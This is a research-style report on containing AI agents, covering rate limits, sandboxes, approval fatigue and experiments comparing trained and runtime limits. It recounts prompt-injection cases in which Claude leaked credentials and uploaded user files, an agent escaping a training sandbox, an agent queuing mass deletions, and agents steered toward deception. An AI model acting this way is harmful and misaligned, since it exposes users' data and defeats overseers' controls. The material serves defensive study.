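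A sandbox also can't stop harm done through actions it permits. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to paste a set of instructions into Claude Code. Most of the instructions looked routine, but one step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment could have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing message and keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

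Blocking unknown addresses isn't always enough. Claude Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the proxy let them through because they were going to an allowed address.

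Anthropic's engineers now suggest treating each entry on the list of allowed addresses as permission to do everything anyone can do through that address. They had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. Their new proxy accepts only the token issued for the current session, so it rejects an attacker's key.

### How a token bucket works

A rate limit bounds the amount an agent can do inside whatever boundary it has. The usual method is the token bucket. (These tokens are permits to act, not units of text.)

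1. The bucket starts full, with B tokens.
2. New tokens arrive at a steady rate of r a minute. If the bucket is already full, they are lost.
3. Each action uses up one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the action has to wait or fail.

In a period of T minutes, the agent can use at most the tokens that were in the bucket at the start and those that arrived since:

actions ≤ B + rT

Suppose an office assistant has a token bucket that holds 20 tokens and refills at 2 a minute. It can take 20 actions at once and then one every 30 seconds. Over 150 minutes, it can take at most 20 + 2 × 150 = 320 actions. If no action can cost the company more than $50, the loss is at most 320 × $50 = $16,000. This limit holds whether the assistant is confused, hijacked or working against the company, as long as every action uses up a token.

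A simpler limit of 120 actions an hour allows the same average rate as the token bucket but larger bursts. If the count resets on the hour, the assistant can take 120 actions just before eleven o'clock and 120 just after, for a total of 240 in two minutes, while the token bucket allows at most 24 in that time.

Anthropic uses token buckets to limit customers' access to its models. *Rate limits* also lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for Anthropic's three standard levels of customer. A customer who reaches their cap normally loses access until the next month. At the lowest level, a customer can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests a minute, but at that rate they would probably reach the $500 cap well before 150 minutes had passed.

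These caps limit what the customer pays for the model, which may have little relation to the damage the agent can do. A request that costs a few cents can produce a command that deletes a database. To get the $16,000 bound, a company has to count actions where they take effect, such as in the payment system.

### Three ways the bound fails

**A rate limit doesn't cap the harm from a single action.** The calculation assumed that no action costs more than $50, but for many actions this can't be guaranteed. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which cloud software runs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A safety check blocked the commands before they ran. A rate limit that counted commands would not have stopped them, because there were only a few.

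For payments, the company can charge tokens by size, at one token per dollar. With a capacity of 1,000 tokens and a refill rate of 100 a minute, the most the assistant can spend in 150 minutes is 1,000 + 100 × 150 = $16,000, the same as before, but a single payment of $5,000 can never go through. This works only if the request includes its size. A command to delete a folder, for example, doesn't include the value of what is in it.

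**Many accounts can act at once.** Fifty assistants with a bucket each can take 16,000 actions in 150 minutes and lose $800,000. One bucket shared by all fifty would bring the maximum loss back down to $16,000. Anthropic similarly sets its limits per organisation, so a customer can't multiply them by running more copies of an agent. Someone could still register several organisations. Anthropic may start new ones on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, which slows this down but doesn't cap the total.

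**Effects can spread by themselves.** After the test with the stolen cloud credentials, the researchers posted the working instructions in Anthropic's internal chat for discussion. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's own agents read that chat. That one message had put the instructions in front of every agent that read the thread. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if anything picked up the instructions, and Anthropic reports no further harm.

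Suppose the instructions also required each agent to pass them on to one new agent every ten minutes. The number of affected agents would double each time, reaching 2¹⁵ = 32,768 after 150 minutes. No agent would have sent more than 15 messages, far below a limit of 320. Shutting down the first agent would leave 32,767 still running.

### The time it takes to stop an agent

The bound also grows with time, so it depends on how quickly people notice a problem and act on it. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training sandbox. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the company's timings. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and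 a half hours after the alert. (It was the company's first such incident since July, when several of its models got around their controls.)

The token bucket in the example didn't apply to OpenAI's agent, but the same timings show how much being slow to stop an agent would harm a company that relied on a token bucket.

| When the agent stops | Minutes since it got through | Most actions | Most it can lose |
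|---|---|---|---|
| At the alert | 12 | 44 | $2,200 |
| When someone acknowledges the alert | 15 | 50 | $2,500 |
| When staff stop it by hand | 162 | 344 | $17,200 |
| After a weekend when nobody notices | 3,600 | 7,220 | $361,000 |

Detection was fast in this case, and almost all the delay came afterwards. A company that had planned around its 12-minute alert would have underestimated the possible loss by a factor of nearly eight. To rely on the lower estimate, it would have to test the automatic stop as well as the alert. Two days before the incident, California's governor had signed an order directing state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

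With a cap on total actions, the maximum loss no longer depends on time. If the assistant can take only 100 actions before a person renews its allowance, it can lose at most $5,000, even over a weekend when nobody is watching. The drawback is that it also stops after 100 useful actions.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic limits for decades, for a similar reason. Losses can build up faster than people can work out what is happening. In the United States, all the exchanges stop together if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls far enough below the previous day's close. The SEC's *Stock market circuit breakers* (the SEC is the US securities regulator) gives the current thresholds:

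| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | no halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | no halt |
| 20% | closed for the day | closed for the day |

These trading halts respond to the total effect, however many traders cause it. A rate limit on each trader wouldn't do this, just as a token bucket on each assistant doesn't limit the total activity of fifty assistants. A company could use a similar halt, pausing all its agents whenever their combined spending in an hour passed a threshold.

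However, limits on the total can miss serious local damage. On May 6, 2010, prices swung violently in many individual stocks, but the market as a whole didn't fall far enough to reach the first threshold for a halt, which was then 10%. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes regulators' first fix, a five-minute pause for any stock whose price moved sharply. A single mistaken trade could set off the pause, because it came after the trade.

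Since 2013, exchanges have instead blocked trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most stocks the band is 5%, 10% or 20% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. This is closer to limiting the size of each action, whereas a bucket limits only the number of actions.

A limit can also change the behaviour of people who expect it to take effect. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, which can trigger it. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. They closed the market twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that analysts thought the thresholds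 were too low and too close together. The regulator suspended the breakers, saying they had done more harm than good, though it denied they were the main cause of the slump.

The American experience has been better. According to the SEC, the 7% breaker stopped trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, studied trades and quotes around these halts and found that prices steadied afterwards on average, and that traders held back just before a halt instead of rushing. Each country has had only a handful of halts, so it's hard to separate the effect of the thresholds from everything else. But the Chinese thresholds were two percentage points apart and the first two American ones are six apart, which fits the analysts' complaint.

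### What limits cost, and how people loosen them

A rate limit that is tight enough to matter will sometimes delay useful work. Suppose the office assistant has 500 invoices to pay at the end of the month. With a full bucket of 20 and a refill rate of 2 a minute, paying them all takes (500 − 20) / 2 = 240 minutes, or four hours. The company could cut the time to two hours by doubling the refill rate to 4 a minute or by raising the capacity to 260.

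| Bucket | Time for 500 invoices | Most it can lose in 12 minutes | Most it can lose in 150 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity 20, refill 2 | 4 hours | $2,200 | $16,000 |
| Capacity 20, refill 4 | 2 hours | $3,400 | $31,000 |
| Capacity 260, refill 2 | 2 hours | $14,200 | $28,000 |

A company that can reliably stop its assistant within a few minutes should raise the refill rate. If stopping it is likely to take more than two hours, a larger bucket is slightly safer. Either change nearly doubles the bound for a slow stop.

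Some limits loosen without anyone deciding that the agent has become safer. Anthropic automatically moves customers to higher levels as they build a history of use, and customers can also ask for an increase. The monthly cap at the top standard level is 400 times the cap at the lowest, and customers with custom arrangements have none. This makes sense for managing demand and fraud, but the heaviest users, who may be running the most agents, get the weakest limits.

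Sandboxes take effort as well as time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Some common programming tools, including Docker, don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests in the documentation that users run them outside it. Isolation also kept customers' security software from monitoring what Claude Cowork was doing.

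Companies that make agents face the same pressure as users. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable if it failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, leaving inside only the code that the agent runs. The company says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls what that code can reach.

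Approval requests probably create the most pressure, because they interrupt people all day. Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways Codex users respond. Some switch to a mode with no sandbox. Others write standing permissions that are far too broad. For example, a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. The rest may keep the prompts but approve commands they don't understand.

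Anthropic has measured the same habits among Claude Code users. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these permissions were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Users who kept the prompts approved 97% of them. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

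The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers may take more care with their own projects. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. Users can also pay attention when the question seems worth it, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A company would therefore do better to ask for approval at a few important steps than for every command.

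Both companies have responded by handing most approvals to another model. In OpenAI's snapshot, the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven refused cases, so only three requests reached a person. Anthropic's version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and the company made it the default for most subscribers in August 2026.

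These reviewers are learned action filters placed at the edge of a sandbox. They are much better than a tired user, but they make the boundary depend on judgement again. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer shouldn't count as protection against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer checks nothing.

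## Experiments that test both approaches on the same task

Most of the experiments described so far tested trained limits or runtime guards separately, but comparing their downsides requires applying both to the same task. Three studies have done roughly this, two with text games and one with a simulated computer network. Almost all the agents they compared were small neural networks trained on a single game or network layout. The results are therefore a better guide to how the limits work than to how today's language models would behave under them.

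### Reward shaping and policy shaping

Reward shaping adds a bonus or a penalty to the reward during training, as an impact penalty does. Policy shaping changes how the agent chooses among its actions and leaves the reward alone. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed it for agents that learn from a human trainer who says "right" or "wrong". With reward shaping, a designer has to decide how many points a "wrong" is worth, and there is no obvious answer. The paper instead treats each label as evidence about which action is best. If the trainer's labels are correct 80% of the time and an action has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the chance that it is a good action is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%.

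One study tested both methods on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer. Policy shaping did clearly better when the trainer commented correctly on every move. When the trainer commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time, the two methods did about equally well in Pac-Man, and policy shaping did better in Frogger. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey, also found that policy shaping generally performed better than the alternatives.

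Those experiments aimed to teach a task faster. To limit an agent, developers can replace the trainer with a classifier that flags harmful actions, and can keep the classifier running after training. Policy shaping is then a runtime guard, because deleting the classifier removes the limit. It is usually less strict than an action filter, since it makes flagged actions less likely without forbidding them.

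### Jiminy Cricket

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and graded every harmful act from 1 (such as trespassing) to 3 (such as killing a person). An agent's immorality score is the sum of these grades for harm to others in one episode. The games' own points are a poor guide to good behaviour, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert players' walkthroughs were immoral.

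In the agent they used, a language model suggests possible commands and a second network learns the value of each one, meaning the future reward it should lead to. The agent picks at random, but strongly favours commands with high values. The researchers limited it in two ways:

- With reward shaping, the agent lost 0.5 points during training for each immoral act.
- With policy shaping, the software subtracted 10 from the value of each flagged command at the moment of choice.

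The flags came either from an "oracle", which used the annotators' own labels, or from a classifier trained on everyday moral judgements. The classifier's only input was the command, written as a sentence such as "I take the lamp." The table gives averages over all the games, each played from five starting points.

| Agent | Immorality | Game completed | Immorality per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
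| No limit | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| Reward shaping, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% | 0.58 |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| Reward shaping, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% | 0.35 |
| Policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Policy shaping, classifier's raw score | 2.42 | 3.08% | 0.79 |
| Policy shaping, classifier for wellbeing | 2.44 | 3.96% | 0.62 |

With the oracle, policy shaping removed 96% of the immorality and reward shaping removed 60%. With the classifier, the results were much closer, at 39% for policy shaping and 31% for reward shaping. (The paper's text gives 64% for policy shaping with the classifier, which doesn't match its tables.) Neither method can do much about harmful commands that the classifier misses, and this classifier answered only 63.4% of questions correctly on a hard test of moral judgement.

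The large gap with the oracle is weaker evidence for policy shaping than it looks, because the two limits had very different strengths. Suppose the agent values stealing a key at 5 and asking for it at 2. Its selection rule then makes it steal 95% of the time. Learning the reward penalty lowers the value of stealing to 4.5, and the agent still steals 92% of the time. Policy shaping subtracts 10 from the value of stealing, which cuts the rate to less than 0.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their policy shaping as effectively a ban, but they report only one size of reward penalty. A reward penalty of 10 might have closed much of the gap.

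Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that reward shaping has the advantage of taking an action's consequences into account. For example, the command "I open the valve" sounds harmless, but the next line of the game might describe a flooded village. A penalty calculated after the action can include the flood, while policy shaping is applied before the outcome is known. The experiment gave reward shaping little chance to benefit from this, since both methods used the same classifier. The oracle gave policy shaping advance knowledge that no real guard would have.

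Policy shaping reduced harm from the start of training, whereas a reward penalty takes effect only after the agent has done something harmful.

Neither method changed the agents' progress much, but no agent completed even 4% of a game on average. The expert walkthroughs finish every game with few unnecessary immoral actions, yet their average immorality score is 14.12. Some harmful acts seem to be necessary to finish these games, so a near-ban on them could limit a more capable agent's progress far more than it limited these agents'.

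### MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, has 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Its annotations cover power as well as ethical violations, which makes it especially relevant to limits on influence. The power score is

Power = average over playthroughs of ( E_physical + E_money + E_wellbeing + E_social )

where each E adds up one kind of effect over all the scenes in a playthrough. The annotators recorded the physical and economic impact of the player's actions, the wellbeing of the characters, and the player's direct social influence over others. This is closer to influence exerted than to power, so a player who hoarded passwords without using them could get a low score.

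Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the benchmark's 30 test games to compare a limit applied during training with one applied afterwards. They trained a plain agent on each game to earn as many points as possible. They also trained a version with an "artificial conscience", a classifier that lowers the values of harmful actions while the agent learns. This is policy shaping, so the experiment doesn't test a reward penalty.

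For the limit applied afterwards, they took the plain agent and mixed its choices with those of a classifier:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

P_agent(a) is the probability that the plain agent would choose action a, P_classifier(a) is higher for actions that seem less harmful, and α is the classifier's weight. If the agent would steal 90% of the time and the classifier's probability for stealing is 5%, the combined agent steals 47.5% of the time when α = 0.5. This is equivalent to tossing a coin at every step to decide whether the agent or the classifier chooses the action.

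In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and the random player's scores for power and violations are set at 100.

| Agent | Game points | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.67 | 163.67 | 162.05 |
| Shaped in training | 27.65 | 106.31 | 105.70 |
| Shaped at test time, weight 0.2 | 19.2 | 103.1 | 106.0 |
| Shaped at test time, weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 96.4 | 100.1 |
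| Shaped at test time, weight 1 | 11.9 | 87.9 | 94.7 |
| Random player | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |

The agent shaped in training lost 2 points and reduced its power score by 57. At half weight, test-time shaping reduced the power score by 67 but lost 14 points, about six times as many for each unit of power removed. At full weight, the agent earned no more points than random play, because that setting discards everything the agent learned about the game and leaves only the classifier, which takes no account of points.

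Even a weight of 0.2 reduced the agent's score by about a third, probably because points in these games often depend on a chain of choices. If an ending requires ten particular choices, an agent that makes only 80% of its own choices will make all ten just 11% of the time.

False alarms may add to the performance loss, because they push the agent away from many harmless actions. The classifier for killing found 94% of the real cases, but its published scores imply that only about one in nine of its flags was correct. Mujtaba and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed violations, which is reasonable for safety.

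The totals also don't show how well test-time shaping worked on its targets. Each agent was steered away from one attribute, such as killing or social influence, and the totals for power and violations are averages over several such agents. At full weight, the agent steered away from killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the agent shaped in training. At half weight its score was 101, about the same as the trained agent's. Targeting one attribute can also increase another kind of harm. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because the games often offer lying as the alternative to murder.

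The two limits were also tested under different conditions. Mujtaba and colleagues trained the agents on the same games they scored them on, while the classifiers used at test time had been trained on other games. Test-time shaping reduced power slightly more despite this disadvantage, but the experiment did not test the trained limit in a new game. Results also varied widely between games. The plain agent's score for physical power averaged 173 with a standard deviation of 193, and with only ten games, the reductions in money, stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

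Mujtaba and colleagues then used test-time shaping to undo the trained limit, steering the agents shaped in training towards deception with a weight of 0.8. The deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than the plain agent's 142. A developer who trains caution into an agent therefore also has to protect the software that turns the agent's outputs into actions.

The study's language-model agents used Llama 2 7B and earned about as many points as random play, so their results can't show how a capable language model would perform. *porting machiavelli to inspect* describes a version of the benchmark that is easier to run on newer models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* used two of the games to test Claude models with a penalty that adjusts itself during play.

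### Cyber defence

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, moved the comparison to a simulated computer network. An attacking program tries to take over machines, and a defending agent can monitor them, remove malware, set up decoys or restore a machine from a clean copy. The defender loses points for compromised machines, for restoring a machine (which interrupts its service) and, most heavily, for attacks that disrupt operations, so a perfect score is 0.

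The researchers left three important servers out of this score, those for logins, the database and the public front end, so a plain agent has no reason to defend them. They wanted the agent to protect the servers' confidentiality, integrity or availability, and used a separate version of the agent for each. Unlike most limits on influence, this requires the agent to do more rather than less. But the design problem is the same as with the vase, because the reward ignores something that people care about.

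For reward shaping, the agent earned a bonus during training whenever its action helped protect the servers. For test-time shaping, the researchers calculated how much each action would help and mixed the plain agent's policy with one that favours the most helpful actions. They also built a switching guard, which leaves the plain agent in control until a protected server is hit, then gives the other policy full control.

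The table shows results on a network of 16 machines, averaged over the three versions. Alignment is the share of steps in which the agent took a protective action. Damage, which the paper calls the resilience drop, is a weighted measure of harm to the three servers.

| Agent | Alignment | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00 | 0.61 | −588 |
| Reward shaping, largest bonus | 0.91 | 0.28 | −841 |
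| Test-time shaping, half weight | 0.53 | 0.32 | −1,306 |
| Test-time shaping, full weight | 1.00 | 0.29 | −4,239 |
| Switching guard | 0.52 | 0.30 | −1,238 |
| Monitoring only | 0.00 | 0.61 | −3,199 |

The alignment score favors test-time shaping because it counts exactly the actions that the method is built to pick. An agent at full weight is almost certain to score 1.00, and one at half weight scores about half, as expected from the coin toss. Damage is a fairer measure, and on it reward shaping did as well as test-time shaping at full weight while losing far fewer points. The full-weight agent spent so much of its time on the three servers that it scored worse than an agent that only watched the network.

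#### Larger networks

Reward shaping then broke down as the network grew. Test-time shaping kept its alignment score of 1.00 at every size.

| Machines | Alignment, reward shaping | Damage, reward shaping | Damage, full-weight test-time shaping | Damage, plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 31 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 46 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 61 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

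Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that building an objective into training doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it in use. That may well be true, but these results don't show it, because the agents on the largest network hardly learned the limit in the first place. The researchers trained new agents for each network size, and the training curves show the bonus fading during training.

The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. They did not try a bonus larger than the one in the table, so a stronger one might have worked. Test-time shaping avoided the problem because the researchers supplied the rule for scoring actions, and the agent had nothing to learn.

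The alignment score also makes the collapse look worse than it was. On the largest network, the version that protects confidentiality scored only 0.06 on alignment, but its damage was 0.35, close to the 0.31 for test-time shaping. The version that protects availability did fail completely, with the same damage as the plain agent.

#### Attackers the agents had not met

The study separately tested distribution shift, using attackers that none of the defenders had trained against. These attackers already knew the network's layout and targeted the protected servers directly.

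| Machines | Damage, reward shaping | Damage, full-weight test-time shaping | Damage, plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 31 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 46 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 61 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

On the two smaller networks, the trained limit held and did better than the guard. It also lowered the agents' scores much less. With 16 machines, the reward-shaped agents scored −342 on average, close to the plain agent's −303, while test-time shaping at full weight scored −3,364. With 46 machines, almost all the damage under reward shaping came from the availability version, which had also failed against the familiar attacker. Where the agents had learned the limit well, it also worked against the new attackers.

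This test was fairly gentle, however, because each new attacker went after the same servers that the agent had learned to protect, and by a more predictable route. The familiar attacker wandered among all three servers, including ones that a given version of the agent wasn't defending, which probably explains why it did more damage. An attack on another kind of machine, or through a kind of action missing from training, would have tested the trained limit harder.

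The trained limit showed a different weakness when the attacker ignored the three servers. With 16 machines, the plain agent scored −729 and the switching guard scored −724, practically the same, because the guard was hardly ever needed. The agent whose reward was shaped for availability scored −955, presumably because it kept protecting servers that nobody was attacking. But the switching guard reacts only after a server has been hit, which leaves a short period without protection.

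### The price in task performance

The table compares each limited agent with the plain agent from the same experiment.

| Experiment and limit | Did the agent train with the limit on? | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Jiminy Cricket, reward shaping with oracle | yes | 1% less progress |
| Jiminy Cricket, policy shaping with oracle | yes | 4% less progress |
| MACHIAVELLI, shaping in training | yes | 7% fewer points |
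| MACHIAVELLI, test-time shaping at half weight | no | 47% fewer points |
| MACHIAVELLI, test-time shaping at full weight | no | 60% fewer points |
| Cyber defence, reward shaping | yes | 1.4 times the losses |
| Cyber defence, switching guard | no | 2.1 times the losses |
| Cyber defence, test-time shaping at full weight | no | 7.2 times the losses |

The limits that lowered scores least were the ones active while the agent learned, whether they changed the reward or the choice of action. In Jiminy Cricket, policy shaping was a guard by the deletion test, yet it lowered the score only slightly. An agent that trains under a limit can look for other ways to earn points, whereas one limited only after training may rely on forbidden actions and has had no practice working around them. Three experiments on different tasks can't establish that this timing makes the difference, and the Jiminy Cricket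 agents made so little progress that they had few points to lose. But timing explains the results better than the idea that guards always lower scores substantially.

A guard added after training can still cause little loss in performance if it rarely intervenes. The switching guard caused less than a third of the loss that full-weight shaping did and prevented almost as much damage. The rule-based filters that Hong and colleagues tested also intervened only when needed, and they even raised task success. Test-time shaping at a fixed weight, by contrast, takes over a share of the agent's decisions even when nothing is wrong.

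The table doesn't account for retraining. With a training penalty, a developer who wants a different balance between safety and performance has to train another agent. Changing the weight of a test-time guard requires no training, which is a considerable advantage if priorities change often, as they might during a cyber attack.

A small loss in score can also mean that the limit isn't working. On the largest network, the availability agent trained with a medium-sized bonus scored −2,173, better than the plain agent's −2,358, but its alignment score was 0.00 and the servers suffered as much damage as they did with no limit.

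## Which limits hold when conditions differ from training

In the cyber defence study, agents that had learned their limit well also kept to it against attackers they had never met. But there is a general argument for expecting the opposite, and for relying on guards whenever an agent's circumstances might change:

1. A trained limit is only what the training situations taught the agent.
2. In use, the agent leaves those situations.
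3. A guard's rule keeps its meaning everywhere.
4. Guards therefore hold where trained limits fail.

A limit learned through training penalties can still hold in situations the agent wasn't trained on, because a lesson from one situation can be correct in another. Whether it holds depends largely on what the agent learned. We also can't assume that runtime guards will hold in new conditions, because their rules can refer to things as different as money spent, a forecast or another model's opinion.

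### How a limit can fail when the agent stays the same

A training budget usually applies to an average. If an agent meets several kinds of situation, its expected cost is

J_C = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

where each p is the share of situations of one kind and each c is the agent's average cost in them. Training tries to bring this total within the budget for the shares and costs that occur during training.

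Suppose the office assistant has a budget of one misdirected email per thousand tasks. It makes no mistakes on English requests but misdirects an email on every Portuguese one. If Portuguese requests make up 0.1% of training, the assistant just meets its budget. Then the company opens an office in Lisbon, and 30% of requests arrive in Portuguese. The same assistant now misdirects 300 emails per thousand tasks. New conditions can also change how much of the budget each kind of task uses, as when policy A began to use more in the two-policy example.

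OpenAI acknowledges in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. When the company gave some staff a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI found that part of the problem was the length of the runs, during which its models were worse at remembering instructions. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

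### The diabetes study

Kwon and colleagues used a diabetes simulator to measure how much a trained limit weakens when the patient changes. The agent recommends meals and extra doses of insulin, which the simulated patient may or may not accept. The agent can see the patient's glucose readings, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body, but not traits such as how strongly the patient responds to insulin.

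All eight methods in the study train an agent to keep a cost within a budget. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO penalize the cost during training, much like the Lagrangian method described earlier. CRPO alternates between raising the reward and reducing the cost. CPO, PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS build the constraint into each policy update.

For each method, the researchers trained nine policies, one for each combination of three age groups and three conditions (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without a pump). Each policy learned from a single simulated patient, to reflect how scarce data on individual patients can be. The researchers then tested the policies on patients who absorbed and responded to insulin differently, and lengthened the episodes from one simulated day to seven.

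The table shows the share of time that patients' blood glucose stayed in the healthy range (70 to 180 mg/dL) and an index of clinical risk.

| Method | In range, training patient | In range, new patients | Risk index, training → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 → 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 → 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 → 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 → 6.14 |
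| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 → 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 → 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 → 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 → 19.97 |

The targets were to keep glucose in range more than 80% of the time and the risk index below 5. Every method except PCPO met both targets on the training patient and missed both on new patients. Across those seven methods, the average time out of range rose from about 3.4 hours a day to 5.9. PCPO did slightly better on new patients, but it had never learned to control glucose.

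This is clear evidence that a limit learned in narrow conditions can fail in wider ones. But each policy was trained on a single patient, which is about as narrow as training can get, and the longer episodes may explain part of the drop. The comparison doesn't show how a policy trained on fifty varied patients would have done.

#### What the shield recovered

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to the same policies, without retraining them. It works like this:

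1. If the patient's glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and makes the patient take carbohydrates.
2. Otherwise, if glucose is at least 80, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy is most likely to choose and pairs each with every available meal size.
3. A neural network forecasts how the patient's glucose would change after each pair.
4. If a forecast falls below 80 or rises too high, the shield makes that choice less likely.

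Between 60 and 80, the shield leaves the policy alone, because small errors in the forecast had made it recommend carbohydrates again and again.

The forecasting network has learned several basic patterns of glucose change. It blends them in the proportions that best fit the patient's recent readings, so it can adjust to a new patient without further training. The next table shows how many percentage points the shield added to the time in range.

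| Method | Type 1 | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 13–14 points comes from CPO and PPO-Lag in one group of patients. Excluding PCPO, the average gain was about 6 points, and patients spent about 83% of their time in range with the shield on. That average gain recovers well over half of what the policies lost when applied to new patients.

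The shield couldn't correct the PCPO policy because the shield works by adjusting the policy's own choices, and it has few good ones to work with if nearly all of them are bad.

### Learning the wrong goal

The glucose policies performed worse in new conditions. An agent can also remain just as capable but pursue the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training, and going to the end seems to have been easier to learn.

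A limit can fail in the same way. The office assistant had learned to ask for approval when a message came from purchasing, rather than when the sum was large. It made no mistakes until marketing sent a large request, which it handled without asking for approval.

More varied training makes this less likely. The researchers trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels, and the agents ran past it less often as the share of such levels grew. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a repeat of the experiment in which varying the coin's position within only the last 20% of a level was enough for agents to learn to collect it anywhere.

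That result complicates the claim that a trained limit is "only what the training situations taught". The agents had never seen a coin near the start, but they had learned a rule that covered that case. Training examples can support several rules, some much broader than the examples, and it is hard to get the agent to learn the right one.

Which of these rules a language model learns also depends on the documents it was trained on. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models were meant to behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

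### When safety training carries over

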